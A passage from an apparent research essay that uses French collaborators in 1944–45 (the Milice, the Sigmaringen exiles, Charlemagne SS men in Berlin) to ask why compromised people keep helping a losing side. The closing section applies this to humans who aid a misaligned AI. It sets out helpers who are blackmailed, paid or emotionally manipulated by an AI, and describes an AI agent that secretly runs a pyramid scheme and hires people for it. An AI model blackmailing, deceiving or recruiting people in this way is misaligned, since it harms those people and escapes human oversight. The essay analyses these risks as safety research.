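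So defendants had a motive to play down their beliefs, and memoirists had a motive to exaggerate theirs. Averaging their accounts would be a mistake, because the two groups were mostly different people. The trial files cover hundreds of ordinary miliciens, many of whom never left France, while the memoirs come from men who had gone to the front.

### Believers who left and opportunists who stayed

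Around Toulouse, many people left despite strong convictions or stayed without them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ideology explained who stayed.

Joseph Pontacq, a First World War veteran in the Basses-Pyrénées, carried a gun for the Milice, praised the German army and approved of sending young Frenchmen to work in Germany. He still resigned when the Milice began fighting other Frenchmen in early 1944. That summer, the members from the canton of Laplume, in the Lot-et-Garonne, signed a joint letter of resignation for the same reason. Of the 312 people whose reasons for leaving are known, 44% gave disagreement over ideals, the most common reason.

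Colonel Airaud, though, seems to have joined for practical reasons. He had retired from the army, arrived from Tunisia in April 1943 and looked for work to supplement his pension and support his family. He found none until the Milice offered him the command of the Hautes-Pyrénées at 4,500 francs a month. He still held that post when his men surrendered. His account of why he joined comes from an interrogation, so he may have been hiding stronger beliefs.

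Ideology still helps to explain some of the keenest members. Albert Fournier, who ran the Milice's youth movement in the Lot, volunteered for the Waffen-SS in April 1944. When the Germans turned him down, he went to Vichy and tried to organise an attack on the Resistance in his own department. Déat joined the Milice on 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, when an opportunist would have been unlikely to join. He told his party to follow him, but its chief in Toulouse refused, and none of the members there seem to have joined.

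People like Pontacq and Fournier shared most of their beliefs, including nationalism and a hatred of communism. When the Milice started killing French people on Germany's behalf, nationalism gave a man a reason to leave and anti-communism gave him a reason to stay. Someone who knew he held both views still couldn't have predicted which he would put first.

### Did belief follow commitment?

The men who stayed may also have held their beliefs partly because they had stayed, if they came to believe whatever justified what they had done. Ideology would then look important in 1945 even if it had played little part in their decision to join.

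Milice leaders tried to instill belief. Boys in the Milice's youth movement had handed out leaflets and sold its newspaper. In June 1944 the Milice opened a school at Pamiers, in Ariège, to give them military and moral training, and 90 young people trained there before mid-August. The Milice then sent them to fight the Resistance.

Showing that beliefs changed requires evidence of what the same person thought before and after. Darnand's case comes closest to providing it. He had been hostile to Germany for most of his life and may have approached the Free French in July 1943, but a month later he swore loyalty to Hitler. He needed German guns and had changed his mind about which allies to fight alongside, but his anti-communism was much older than the oath.

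The labour draft offers a more promising way to test whether service creates conviction, because it pushed some men born between 1920 and 1922 into the Milice who might otherwise never have joined. If it does, their letters from the summer of 1944 should resemble those of men who had joined as believers. Their conduct would be harder to interpret, because by then they also had crimes to answer for and comrades to worry about, and because their chiefs had sent some of the least enthusiastic to Germany.

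There is some evidence that commitment did not reliably produce belief. On 5 March 1944 the authorities ordered French SS men and miliciens in Paris to hear Léon Degrelle, the Rexist leader, who had just escaped from an encirclement in Ukraine. Audiat writes that they applauded as if Degrelle were giving their funeral oration, because they felt they could no longer get out. Audiat was guessing at their thoughts, but the applause alone doesn't prove they agreed with Degrelle.

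Events at Ulm that autumn are more telling. About 3,500 men of the Franc-Garde were training there after fleeing to Germany, and most had given up their homes to get there. On 23 October Darnand announced that every man fit to fight should join the Waffen-SS, but that he would accept only volunteers. According to Berrardelli, between 50 and 100 men volunteered at first, or 3% at most. Milice leaders then got men to sign enlistment forms, sometimes by threatening them with a concentration camp, and sent about 1,800 to the SS. Some 300 of them soon returned to the Milice because they refused to bear arms. Berrardelli thinks they didn't want to fight a battle that was already lost, especially in German uniform. Even after following Darnand across the Rhine, they wouldn't fight for Germany, though they may have hated communism as much as ever.

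## The exiles at Sigmaringen and Ulm, 1944–45

The men at Ulm who refused to fight for Germany still ate German rations and slept in German barracks, and many had wives and children in camps elsewhere in the country. This dependence on Germany could keep them on the losing side even if they had stopped believing in it.

### How dependence differs from burned bridges

A collaborator is dependent if he relies on the power he serves for food, papers, shelter and his family's safety. A milicien who wanted to quit in Toulouse could go and stay with a cousin, but once he was in southern Germany he had no relatives to stay with and the Germans controlled his rations.

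Someone can be dependent without having done anything they could be punished for at home. A milicien's young daughter had committed no crime in France, but in Germany she was completely dependent. Touvier, who hid in France under a death sentence, was in the opposite position. A pardon would have solved his problem, but the girl would still have needed a way to get home.

In the choice formula, dependence lowers the payoff from defecting, whoever wins. Suppose the minor helper from the earlier example is now in Germany, and defecting would lower his payoff by 30 because he would lose his rations and the police might arrest him. Defecting is then worth −10 if Germany wins and 30 if it loses, while staying is still worth 80 or 20. He should now stay until Germany's chance of winning falls below 10%, instead of 40%. If defecting lowers his payoff by more than 40, he should stay whatever Germany's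 chances are.

Exiles who hid would also have lost their patron's food and risked punishment, so dependence could explain why they didn't hide, which the burned-bridges explanation couldn't. But dependence lasts only while the patron can still feed and punish people. So if it kept the exiles with the Germans, we would expect them to have looked for the safest work they could get, and to have left as soon as the German state stopped functioning.

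### Pétain, Laval and the commission

On 17 August 1944 Otto Abetz, the German ambassador in Paris, received orders to move the French government to Belfort whether or not it agreed. From then on Pétain and Laval regarded themselves as prisoners, according to Becker's *Die Trikolore vor Schloß Sigmaringen*, an article based largely on local archives. They stopped governing but wouldn't resign. This was awkward for the Germans because, according to HistoryNet, Hitler thought the French would accept only Pétain or a leader Pétain had approved.

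In September the Germans took both men to Sigmaringen, a town of about 5,000 people on the Danube. The Gestapo had evicted the prince of Hohenzollern from his castle to make room for them. By the end of the month around 2,000 French people had settled in the town.

Fernand de Brinon, Vichy's former representative to the Germans in Paris, led a substitute government called the Governmental Commission for the Defence of National Interests. Déat looked after French workers in Germany, General Eugène Bridoux was responsible for prisoners of war, and the newspaper owner Jean Luchaire ran propaganda. Darnand was supposed to be interior minister, though Brinon joked that there was "no interior and no affairs". Darnand was also in charge of the Milice and the other French forces on the German side.

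The commission had a guard of miliciens, a daily newspaper, and embassies from Germany, Japan and Mussolini's remaining state in northern Italy. Its radio station, "Ici la France" ("This is France"), started in November. According to Radio TSF's *This Is France !*, the station had a staff of about 80 and broadcast for an hour and a half each evening, largely recorded music and hopeful talk of wonder weapons. The Milice had its own quarter-hour slot. Luchaire later told a court that he'd had more than 200 people working for him when 15 would have been enough.

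Posts like these were worth having even when they involved no work. The castle's rooms went to people by rank, and Pétain's ration cards gave him six times the normal allowance, while the French in the town lived on potatoes and cabbage.

*Un château en Allemagne* (1980), Henry Rousso's best-known history of the exile, describes Pétain pretending not to see Laval when they passed in the courtyard. Such scenes make the exile easy to treat as a farce, which Klünemann (2016) objects to in *Nur eine tragikomische Episode?*. He argues that the core of French fascism had gathered at Sigmaringen, with its antisemitism and its hatred of the Republic, and that Pétain and Laval were only extras who made it look legal. This fits the commission well but the people in the town less well, since many of them had come out of fear or because a relative was going.

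### Doriot's rival committee

Doriot refused to join the commission. He settled on Mainau, an island in Lake Constance, and the Germans came to prefer him to Brinon. On 23 November the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, ordered the arrest of Bernard Ménétrel, Pétain's doctor and closest adviser. Becker thinks Ribbentrop wanted to make Pétain more willing to recognise Doriot, but Pétain didn't give way.

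On 6 January 1945 Doriot announced his own liberation committee on his radio station and called on the French to fight beside Hitler for a Europe without communists or Jews. The commission could do nothing about it. On 22 February he was driving to a meeting meant to unite the two groups when aircraft, probably Allied fighters, fired on his car and killed him. HistoryNet reports that Jean-Paul Cointet (*Sigmaringen*, 2003) cites a theory that the Gestapo killed him, but he was the Germans' favourite by then and they had little reason to.

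Neither Brinon nor Doriot controlled any part of France. They could compete only for German recognition, which brought transmitters, rations and a claim to speak for the two million or so French prisoners and workers in Germany. Dependence on the Germans therefore gave the leaders a reason to offer them more and their followers a reason to do as little as possible.

### Believers, fugitives, dependants and prisoners

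The exiles had at least four reasons for being in Germany:

- Believers wanted to go on serving the German cause. Doriot could have lived quietly on his island, but he started a new movement.
- Fugitives were afraid of French justice. In November the exiles heard on the radio that a firing squad had shot the journalist Georges Suarez, and in February they heard the same about the writer Robert Brasillach. Neither man had held any government post.
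- Dependants had followed a husband or father, or had run out of other places to go. They included most of the Milice's women and children.
- Prisoners were there because the Germans had taken them by force.

People's actions once they had a choice help to tell these groups apart. Pétain and Laval both claimed to be prisoners. In April 1945 Pétain gave himself up to the French at the Swiss border, which fits his claim. Laval took a German plane to Barcelona, so even if he had been a prisoner, he was also a fugitive. The novelist Louis-Ferdinand Céline, who had written antisemitic pamphlets and was working as a doctor in Sigmaringen, left for Denmark in early March, while the commission was still sitting.

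Many people belonged to more than one group. Darnand, for example, believed in the fight against communism and could also expect to face a firing squad if he returned to France.

### How many miliciens crossed the Rhine

Darnand gathered his men in Alsace in September, in a concentration camp at Schirmeck that the Germans had emptied for him. Two weeks of rest and sport improved their morale, but Berrardelli says the miliciens from Toulouse were dejected when they heard they would be crossing the Rhine. The men crossed on 22 September.

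Berrardelli puts the total at nearly 5,000 men, women and children. Bene (2016), in *A Nagy Károly hadosztály*, a history of the French Waffen-SS division, counts almost 10,000 people in Alsace, about 60% of them members and the rest relatives. HistoryNet's figure of 10,000 militiamen at Ulm probably includes their families. Berrardelli's 5,000 may count only members, because the men in the table below could account for all of it, and a single camp at Siessen held more than 1,200 women and children.

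| Where the miliciens went | Berrardelli | Bene |
|---|---|---|
| Waffen-SS | 1,500 to 1,800 | about half of 4,000 who signed up |
| German factories | 500 to 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Sigmaringen | 500 | 500 |
| Heuberg camp, unfit to fight | 700 to 1,000 | 800 |

### Darnand's bargain with the SS

Milice leaders had hoped to keep their men together as a fighting force. But after talks with Gottlob Berger, who ran SS recruitment, Darnand agreed to give a third of them to the Waffen-SS and a third to German industry, and keep the rest.

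Bene writes that the Germans promised to make Darnand a kind of political organiser for the Charlemagne brigade in return for his best men, and he expected to shape the brigade for his own purposes. When he visited the training camp, Gustav Krukenberg, the German general who supervised the unit, told him very politely that he wasn't welcome. Bene takes this from Rousso's history. By then Darnand had handed over the men and had nothing left to threaten the Germans with.

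The men themselves had been reluctant from the start, and some of the 1,800 or so signed only under threat of a concentration camp. The numbers are uncertain. Bene's figure of 4,000 signatures exceeds the whole Franc-Garde at Ulm, so it is probably too high or includes men from elsewhere. Some authors put the transfers at 2,000 to 2,500, but Max Knipping, Darnand's former delegate in northern France, told French investigators in 1945 that there were 1,800. The writer Jean Mabire describes a substantial number of volunteers, but Berrardelli considers his books romanticised and prefers the court files.

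The 300 who refused to bear arms seem to have gone back to the Milice, so the threat of a camp may have been partly a bluff, but the men who signed couldn't have known that.

Others avoided the SS in different ways. Yves Doumerc, a teacher with severe scoliosis, went through four medical examinations to get an exemption. André Delpech, a farmer who had fought the maquis in the Alps and the Limousin, reported sick at Ulm and ended up working in a factory. He had a lot to answer for in France, but this didn't make him keener to fight. Several dozen men from the Toulouse region, mostly over forty, refused to join the SS and worked in the Milice's family camps. The SS rejected one of the few enthusiasts, 19-year-old Gustave Havre, after he told a doctor that his mother came from Martinique.

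The miliciens made up about a quarter of Charlemagne's roughly 7,000 men. *Collaboration militaire française pendant la Seconde Guerre mondiale* (Bene, 2010) reports that the unit's morale was low that autumn because the men thought they had lost both France and the war.

Having their families in Germany made it harder for collaborators to desert. In the second half of August the Germans evacuated 2,427 relatives of collaborators through Dijon and scattered them across Germany, where many lived in very bad conditions. There seems to be no evidence that the Germans used them as hostages, but a man who deserted would have left his wife and children dependent on the Germans for food.

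### The "white maquis"

The Germans also trained exiles to go back to France and set up "white maquis", underground groups that would fight the Allies and de Gaulle's government much as resisters had fought the Germans.

Doriot's PPF made the biggest effort, with hundreds of men trained in espionage and about a thousand hidden stores of sabotage equipment. Between 300 and 400 miliciens went through the Milice's own schools, and about 80 of them parachuted into France. The authorities caught most of the parachutists within days. Pigoreau's *Maquis blancs* (2022) puts the number of people sent in at several hundred, but that figure includes the PPF and other groups.

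Étienne Delrieu, a milicien who knew about radios, learned Morse code and encryption at one of these schools. His team had four members: a radio operator, a saboteur, a political agitator and a recruiter. The Americans captured him before he got a mission.

An agent who landed in France no longer needed German rations and could have gone to the police or to his relatives. What he did there would be good evidence of whether he was loyal, but most agents were free too briefly to show much. Joining the training schools isn't clear evidence of loyalty either, because some men joined to avoid the front. Maurice Frochot, a 37-year-old engineer, chose the training over the Waffen-SS.

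On 20 October 1944 a group of miliciens made a failed attack on a camp for German prisoners of war in Ariège, near the Spanish border. Berrardelli takes this as proof that miliciens had come back from Spain. If he is right, these men had already escaped both the French courts and the Germans, so neither fear nor dependence can explain why they returned.

### Darnand in northern Italy

After Krukenberg turned him away, Darnand had few men left except those at Heuberg, whom even their comrades called tramps. In March 1945 about 500 of them formed a battalion. Nearly 200 were under twenty, many others were in their fifties, and one, Prosper Lamielle, was 64. On 12 March Darnand offered the Germans in Italy his help against the partisans, and they used the battalion to keep order in the Valtellina, an Alpine valley next to Switzerland.

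In Berrardelli's account, the battalion fought only once, on 18 April, when communist partisans who hadn't heard of a local truce attacked it. Thirteen miliciens died. One company commander, Henri de Pous, never fought the partisans and helped feed the town of Grosotto. The battalion surrendered on 29 April. Bene dates the first clash to 10 April and adds a second on 28 April, in which another 25 men died. He also says the partisans offered to let the survivors go to Switzerland, but the Swiss border guards sent them back.

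Darnand may have been looking for a way out himself. Michèle Cointet, in her history of the Milice, thinks he went to Italy hoping to reach South America, and Bene says he later tried to get on a ship there. He also had money. During the retreat, miliciens with his written authority had taken 190 million francs from a bank in Belfort, and he hid the Milice's loot in the Italian mountains. So he depended much less on the Germans than the old men and boys he commanded did.

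### What happened to the leaders

TracesOfWar's *Governmental Commission of Sigmaringen (1944-1945)* supplies most of the dates of death for the commission's members and Doriot.

| Leader | End |
|---|---|
| Pétain | Death sentence in August 1945, which de Gaulle commuted to life in prison; died in 1951 |
| Laval | Spain sent him back to Austria, where the Americans handed him to the French; firing squad, October 1945 |
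| Brinon | Firing squad, April 1947 |
| Darnand | Captured in Italy in June 1945; firing squad, October 1945 |
| Luchaire | Firing squad, February 1946 |
| Déat | Hid in a monastery near Turin; died in January 1955 |
| Bridoux | Escaped to Spain; died in June 1955 |
| Doriot | Died in the air attack of February 1945 |

### Loyalty or nowhere else to go?

Most of the miliciens in Germany were probably there more because they had no alternative than out of loyalty. When Darnand asked the men at Ulm for volunteers, about 97% did not come forward, even though they should have been an unusually committed group. So many others had already resigned, hidden or slipped away from the convoys before the Rhine.

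The timing of the departures also fits the explanation that the exiles stayed because they depended on the Germans. The French in Sigmaringen began leaving for the south around the start of April 1945, after the Americans had crossed the Rhine. Some had probably lost faith in a German victory much earlier. Eighty miliciens spent several weeks that winter in Wilflingen, a village near Sigmaringen, where the parish priest wrote that they still talked of Hitler winning. He had the impression that in their hearts they feared a German defeat and didn't want to believe it.

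But the miliciens who went to Germany were partly responsible for their own dependence on the Germans. Hundreds of others had gone home or hidden in the summer of 1944, when they could still do so among people they knew. Those who went to Germany were often avoiding a real risk of being shot, but they put themselves and their families in German hands.

Loyalty seems to explain Doriot and the miliciens who came back from Spain better than it explains Brinon and Luchaire, who had good reason to fear a French court and also enjoyed being ministers.

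Frochot left when the Germans no longer had any use for him. His school had closed by 30 April 1945, and he got false papers and some money. He set off for France alone and on foot, telling American patrols that he was a French worker on his way home. This was easy to believe, because more than a million French workers had been in Germany the previous autumn. He reached Paris on 7 June and was free until August, when the man who was supposed to get him into Spain betrayed him.

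## French and Scandinavian SS volunteers in Berlin, 1945

Most French exiles in Germany tried to avoid the front. But in April 1945, several hundred Frenchmen in the Waffen-SS chose to stay in a combat unit when their general offered them other work, and some fought in Berlin until the garrison surrendered. The men who took the other work also depended on Germany and could not safely return to France, so neither fact explains why the others chose combat.

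### How 7,300 men became 30

Jewish Virtual Library's *The SS (Schutzstaffel)* gives Charlemagne's strength in February 1945 as 7,340, well short of a full division. Bene says about 4,500 men fought that month in Pomerania, on the Baltic coast. When the Soviets attacked on 24 February, the French had hardly any heavy weapons and some of their units were still on the way. They soon lost about a third of their men.

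By 4 March the Soviets had surrounded most of the survivors at Körlin. That night Krukenberg, the division's German general, slipped out with his most reliable battalion, commanded by Henri Fenet, a former milicien. Another column of about 2,000 men left hours late, partly because former members of the LVF wouldn't abandon their belongings. They were still crossing open country near Belgard when the fog lifted the next morning, and Soviet tanks and guns destroyed the column. Fenet's men kept to the woods, picked up about 100 survivors and broke out along the coast.

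| Date | Number of men |
|---|---|
| February 1945 | 7,340 in the division |
| Late February | About 4,500 in action in Pomerania |
| 16 March | 724 in Fenet's battalion |
| Early April | 1,100 to 1,200 at Neustrelitz, north of Berlin |
| 24 April | 320 to 330 leave for Berlin; about 80 turn back |
| 26 April, evening | At most 150 |
| 1 May, evening | About 30 |

The men missing from the later rows include the dead, many prisoners, and about 1,200 Frenchmen who had gathered at Wildflecken, the division's training camp in central Germany.

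The exact figures are less reliable than they look. According to *33. Waffen-Grenadier-Division der SS "Charlemagne" (französische Nr. 1)*, the Bundesarchiv (German Federal Archives) guide to the division's file, no official records survive and the file contains only post-war writings. Bene cites this file throughout, so many of his archival footnotes lead back to post-war accounts. The scale of the losses is probably right, since veterans had little reason to invent the disaster at Belgard.

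### Krukenberg's offer

Morale at Neustrelitz was mixed. Some men stole, looted or deserted, all of which carried the death penalty. The French officers were reluctant to enforce it, but Krukenberg insisted, and the unit executed about a dozen Frenchmen in March and April.

In early April he also gave the men a choice. In a 1973 account, he recalled telling them that he wanted only volunteers and fighters beside him. Anyone else could give up armed combat but would stay in the SS as a worker.

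The best estimate is that about two-thirds of the men chose to fight and the rest chose to work. Bene reports 800 fighters and 400 workers, while Jewish Virtual Library, which isn't an independent source, gives 700 and 400. The totals may differ because about 100 men arrived from Danzig on 10 April. Another common version has only about 700 men in all, of whom roughly 350 stayed to fight. This probably mixes up two dates, because Bene gives 700 (300 fighters and 400 workers) as the number left at Neustrelitz after the Berlin contingent had gone.

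The choice was only partly free. Nobody could go home, and the workers still had to build defences and tank traps for the same regiment. A man who had just seen the unit shoot deserters might also have wondered what would happen if he asked to stop fighting. But 400 men did ask, and Krukenberg seems to have kept his word, since the labour battalion stayed unarmed and retreated west ahead of the fighters.

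The wording of the offer depends on Krukenberg's memory, and he had an interest in how people saw these men. Schöttler's *Dreierlei Kollaboration* traces Krukenberg's career from a Franco-German committee in the 1920s, through a short time in charge of German radio in 1933, to the French SS. In the 1960s he gave many lectures on Franco-German reconciliation that left out the years 1933 to 1945. Someone with this history would probably rather remember leading free volunteers than men who were afraid of his firing squads. Because the labour battalion existed, he probably did offer some sort of choice, but he may have made it sound more generous than it was.

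Two-thirds is far more than the share at Ulm, where about 3% of the Franc-Garde had volunteered for the SS six months earlier. But the men at Neustrelitz were a highly selected group who had joined the SS, gone through Pomerania and not yet deserted, whereas most of the miliciens at Ulm had never fought at the front.

The French at Wildflecken were much less keen. They included recruits still in training, a punishment company and stragglers from other units. They set out on 30 March to escape the Americans. By the time they reached Regensburg on 14 April, steady desertion had reduced them from about 1,200 men to 600. So of the 2,300 or 2,400 Frenchmen at the two camps, around 1,000 had deserted or opted out of combat by the middle of April.

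The fighters faced a second decision on the night of 23 April, when Krukenberg received orders to go to Berlin and permission to take a battalion with him. Bene writes that every man who had chosen combat volunteered again. Veterans may have exaggerated this, and at least one officer was reluctant to follow. Major Boudet-Gheusi, who was supposed to bring the rest of the regiment to Berlin, was tired of the war.

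The number who left for Berlin is a poor measure of willingness, because Krukenberg could find only nine trucks and two cars. Two trucks ran out of fuel, and about 80 men had to go back. If Bene's figures are right, only about 250 Frenchmen reached the city.

### Danes and Norwegians in the Nordland division

Krukenberg had orders to take over another SS division, Nordland, and the French battalion fought as part of it. The high command had lost confidence in Nordland's commander, Joachim Ziegler. On the road to Berlin, the French met some of Ziegler's signallers, who said he had told them to withdraw to Schleswig-Holstein, near the Danish border.

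The SS set up Nordland in 1943 and intended it for Scandinavian volunteers, but never found enough and filled most of the places with Germans and ethnic Germans from south-eastern Europe. When Krukenberg arrived, the division had about 1,600 men and a few tanks. Its two infantry regiments, Norge and Danmark, had 600 to 700 men between them. There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of how many were Norwegian or Danish, but Scandinavians had been a minority from the beginning, so there were probably a few hundred at most.

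These men came from a much larger movement. According to Helion's summary of Kenneth Estes's history *A European Anabasis*, 100,000 West Europeans volunteered to fight for Germany against the Soviet Union, two-thirds of them from Spain and the Netherlands. The historians Claus Bundgård Christensen, Niels Bo Poulsen and Peter Scharff Smith estimated in a 1998 book that around 6,000 Danes served in the Waffen-SS and about 2,000 died. Many of the Danish volunteers came from the Danish Nazi party or from the German-speaking minority near the border.

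Historians disagree about how far such volunteers were idealists. In *Building a Nazi Europe* (2017), Martin Gutmann studied Danes, Swedes and Swiss who became SS officers. He found that many were educated, well-travelled men who believed in a new European order, and rejected the older picture of them as misfits and adventurers. Estes, who looked at the units as a whole, found mixed motives, including adventure, better food and escaping a criminal record at home. Both could be right, because officers had usually made a career of the SS, unlike many ordinary soldiers.

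Enlisting had also been a less irreversible step for the Danes than for the French. Denmark's government stayed in office under the occupation and in 1941 allowed recruitment for a Danish corps to fight the Soviet Union, so a Dane who enlisted that year could reasonably have thought it was legal. By 1945, though, he can't have expected to be welcomed home, and after the war Danish courts convicted the volunteers under a retroactive law.

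Nobody seems to have given the Danes and Norwegians a choice like the one Krukenberg gave the French. They were in Berlin because Hitler ordered their division into the city on 22 April, so their presence is much weaker evidence of willingness than the French volunteers' presence.

### Loyalty to comrades

Soldiers often say they fought for the men next to them. The best-known study of this idea is a 1948 article by the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who had worked in Allied psychological warfare. They studied why most German units held together until very late in the war, using captured documents, reports from the front, and interrogations and regular opinion surveys of prisoners of war.

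Shils and Janowitz concluded that a German soldier usually kept fighting as long as his squad or platoon gave him food, protection, respect and affection. Politics mattered less directly. Deserters were often men who had never fitted in. But they also described a hard core of convinced Nazis, perhaps 10 to 15% of enlisted men, who helped to hold these small groups together.

Their study has two main problems. Prisoners had good reason to tell their captors that they had fought for their friends and not for Hitler. The historian Omer Bartov also pointed out that losses on the Eastern Front were so heavy that many of these small groups didn't survive for long. The soldiers kept fighting anyway, which Bartov attributed largely to ideology and brutal discipline.

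Comradeship fits the choice to fight on in April fairly well. The men of Fenet's battalion had just spent two weeks fighting their way out of Pomerania together. If nearly all of the 724 who got out chose combat, they made up most of the 700 to 800 men who did. At Wildflecken, where many of the men were recruits or stragglers who hardly knew each other, half deserted.

But we don't know how many of Fenet's men were among the fighters. If the men chose out of loyalty to their comrades, whole squads should have made the same choice, and lists of who joined each battalion might show whether they did. The contrast with Wildflecken is also ambiguous, since those men were marching through southern Germany with the Americans behind them and probably found it easier to desert. Bartov's objection applies here too, because Fenet had to reorganise his battalion during the retreat to absorb stragglers,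 so many of the men at Neustrelitz had known each other for only a few weeks.

Comradeship also doesn't always make people fight. The miliciens at Ulm had comrades, often from the same town or family, but staying with them meant staying in the Milice and out of the SS. At Neustrelitz, the men who had survived together were a combat battalion with a popular commander. In both places, loyalty would have encouraged men to do what their friends were doing.

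It is also hard to separate comradeship from ideology. Chemins de mémoire's *The Waffen-SS* attributes the massacres that Waffen-SS units committed in France in 1944 to heavy indoctrination, experience on the Eastern Front and a sense of belonging to an elite, and a man could get all three from the same unit.

### Field courts and encirclement

Compulsion is a simpler explanation. German military courts executed roughly 15,000 of their own soldiers during the war, and on 9 March 1945 Hitler set up a "flying" court martial that could try soldiers of any rank and have them shot at once. The dozen or so executions at Neustrelitz killed about 1% of the men there in roughly six weeks.

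Fear of execution can explain why men didn't desert, but it can't easily explain why two-thirds of them chose combat over labour, because Krukenberg had offered them a way to stop fighting without being shot. Some may have distrusted him or been ashamed to step forward. But if most of the men had been fighting only out of fear of their own side, we would expect far more than a third to have accepted his offer.

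The Soviets finished surrounding Berlin just after the French arrived, so deserters no longer had anywhere safe to go. Surrender was dangerous too, since some Soviet soldiers shot prisoners wearing SS badges or decorations for destroying tanks.

The 300 or so fighters who stayed behind at Neustrelitz make a useful comparison, because they had made the same choice in April but weren't surrounded in a city. They fought off a small Soviet tank attack on 29 April and then retreated west. On 2 May, after hearing that Hitler was dead, Boudet-Gheusi disbanded the unit and advised his men to surrender to the British, and most of them did. The men in Berlin might well have done the same if they had been able to. (Surrendering in the west wasn't always safe either. On 8 May, French troops in Bavaria shot a dozen French SS prisoners without trial.)

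Encirclement can't explain why the French went to Berlin. Krukenberg had to take a long detour to avoid the Soviet advance, so his men must have realised they might not get out. Most German units near the capital that received similar orders never arrived.

Even inside the Soviet encirclement, many soldiers managed to stop fighting. *The German Defense of Berlin* (Willemar, 1953), a study for the US Army based largely on participants' memories, describes thousands of soldiers hiding in cellars and bunkers towards the end. A Latvian battalion went over to the Soviets immediately. Officers could hold stragglers together only through harsh punishment. But some defenders threatened to kill the German officers who brought news of the surrender.

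Willemar's explanation is close to Shils and Janowitz's. He thought men fought when they kept close ties with their comrades and superiors, and that anonymous soldiers didn't. He was a former German colonel, and this explanation was easier for his profession to accept than Nazism or firing squads. But he also listed fear of the Russians, a sense of duty, fanaticism and the hope that the Western Allies would turn against Stalin.

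The French would have found it harder than Germans to hide in a Berlin cellar, since many of them presumably spoke little German and had no family in the city. Compulsion therefore explains much of why they kept fighting after 25 April, while comradeship and conviction better explain the decisions that brought them to Berlin.

### The last defenders of Hitler's bunker

After the war, the French battalion became famous, at least among admirers of the Waffen-SS, as the last defenders of Hitler's bunker, which was next to the Reich Chancellery, the seat of government. The German edition of a book by Jean Mabire has the phrase "last defenders of the Reich Chancellery" in its subtitle. The Bundesarchiv's reading list includes this book and three others by Mabire, along with one by "Saint-Loup", the pen name of Marc Augier, who had served on the Eastern Front in German uniform. Both men wrote to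 make the volunteers look heroic. Bene's account of Berlin relies heavily on them, on memoirs by Fenet and his men, and on Krukenberg.

The outline of the battle in these accounts is plausible. On 26 April the French attacked in Neukölln, a district in the south-east of the city, gained some ground and had to give it up the same day. They lost more than half their men. The survivors then fought in small groups in the streets south of the Chancellery, using hand-held anti-tank weapons. Their range was so short that the men had to let the tanks come very close, and the rubble helped them hide.

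Their tank count is harder to believe. Krukenberg credited Nordland with destroying 108 Soviet tanks, 62 of them attributed to the French. The daily figures Bene reports add up to only about 40, though he doesn't have one for every day. The French total may also include 14 tanks attributed to Weber, a German lieutenant who commanded one of the companies.

Krukenberg also thought that SS units had destroyed about 800 armoured vehicles during the siege. According to official Soviet figures, the three army groups in the Berlin operation lost about 2,000 tanks and self-propelled guns over its full three weeks. The SS troops inside the city are unlikely to have caused 40% of these losses in little more than a week. General histories that repeat the French count probably got it from the same few witnesses, so their agreement adds little evidence. As Bene says, Krukenberg was clearly exaggerating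 when he said that the Russians would have taken Berlin a week earlier without the French.

Independent evidence supports the story's setting more than its heroics. The Bundesarchiv's outline, which comes from a standard reference work on German units, confirms the heavy losses in Pomerania and the plan to rebuild a single regiment near Neustrelitz, but doesn't mention Berlin. Willemar confirms that Nordland was in the city and says it was weaker than a tank division that was down to about half strength. His list of the main units doesn't name Charlemagne, but he may have counted the French as part of Nordland.

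Better evidence probably exists in Berlin, where the Bundesarchiv notes that lists of identity tags and casualty reports by name survive. In *Hans Robert Jauß*, Westemeier (2015) used casualty reports to establish where and when the units of Jauß, a German SS officer who later became a famous literary scholar, fought. A similar search for Fenet's battalion might show how many Frenchmen died in Berlin and on which days, though the reports may well have stopped before the fighting ended.

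The French were only some of the Chancellery's defenders. Willemar puts several thousand SS men under Wilhelm Mohnke in the government district. Even in Bene's account, Danes, Norwegians, German tank crews and about 100 elderly policemen were fighting beside or near the French. By the evening of 1 May, the battalion was down to about 30 men in the SS security headquarters, a few hundred metres from the Chancellery. The Soviets broke through elsewhere and did not attack the French again that day.

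Hitler killed himself on 30 April. Krukenberg found out the following evening, when Mohnke asked whether he wanted to go on defending the sector. Krukenberg refused because he thought it was pointless, and ordered his units to break out that night. But the officer carrying the order disappeared, and it never reached Fenet.

Fenet's men stayed through the night of 1 May because nobody had told them to leave. On the morning of 2 May, his patrols found that the neighbouring units had gone. German and Soviet officers arrived together to tell him that the garrison had surrendered, but he suspected a trick and led his men through the metro tunnels to the Chancellery, where he saw a Soviet flag. He then tried to take them west towards Potsdam, but the Soviets captured them around midday.

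## What the history predicts about people who have helped a misaligned AI

How well the French history applies to people who help a misaligned AI depends on who they might be and how much they would know. The Frenchmen who fought in Berlin knew whose side they were on, but someone who helps a misaligned AI may not even know that an AI is involved.

### Five kinds of helper

A compromised helper is someone who has aided a misaligned AI in a way that could bring them punishment or disgrace if others found out. The help might be as large as giving the AI access to a company's computers or as small as not reporting something odd. People could end up in this position in at least five ways.

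| Kind of helper | Why they help | What might make them stop |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | They don't know what the task is for | Finding out |
| Paid | They know or suspect that something is wrong, but want the money | The money stops, or the risk gets too high |
| Blackmailed | The AI threatens to reveal a secret | Protection, or a belief that the AI can't carry out its threat |
| Emotionally attached | They love the AI or see it as a friend | Realising that it has deceived them |
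| Convinced | They think the AI ought to win | Seeing it act against what they believe in |

The Milice had rough equivalents of most of these. A farm servant signed a membership form he couldn't read, Mirande stayed for the free meals, and men at Ulm signed up for the SS under threat of a concentration camp. Fournier, the youth leader from the Lot, was convinced. Emotional attachment is harder to match, although many miliciens were devoted to Pétain without having met him.

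People can also move from one kind to another. For example, someone might take a harmless-looking job online, learn afterwards what it was for, and then get a message threatening to tell the police. He began as an unwitting helper and is now being blackmailed, though he never chose a side.

### When the law treats help as a crime

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers what happens when AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) hire people to do parts of a crime. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to make lots of money. The agent starts an illegal pyramid scheme, which the user never wanted, and hires people to set up the company and organise its meetings.

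AI agents already hire people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where agents can pay people to do physical tasks. One advertisement was for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man outside a club in Barcelona.

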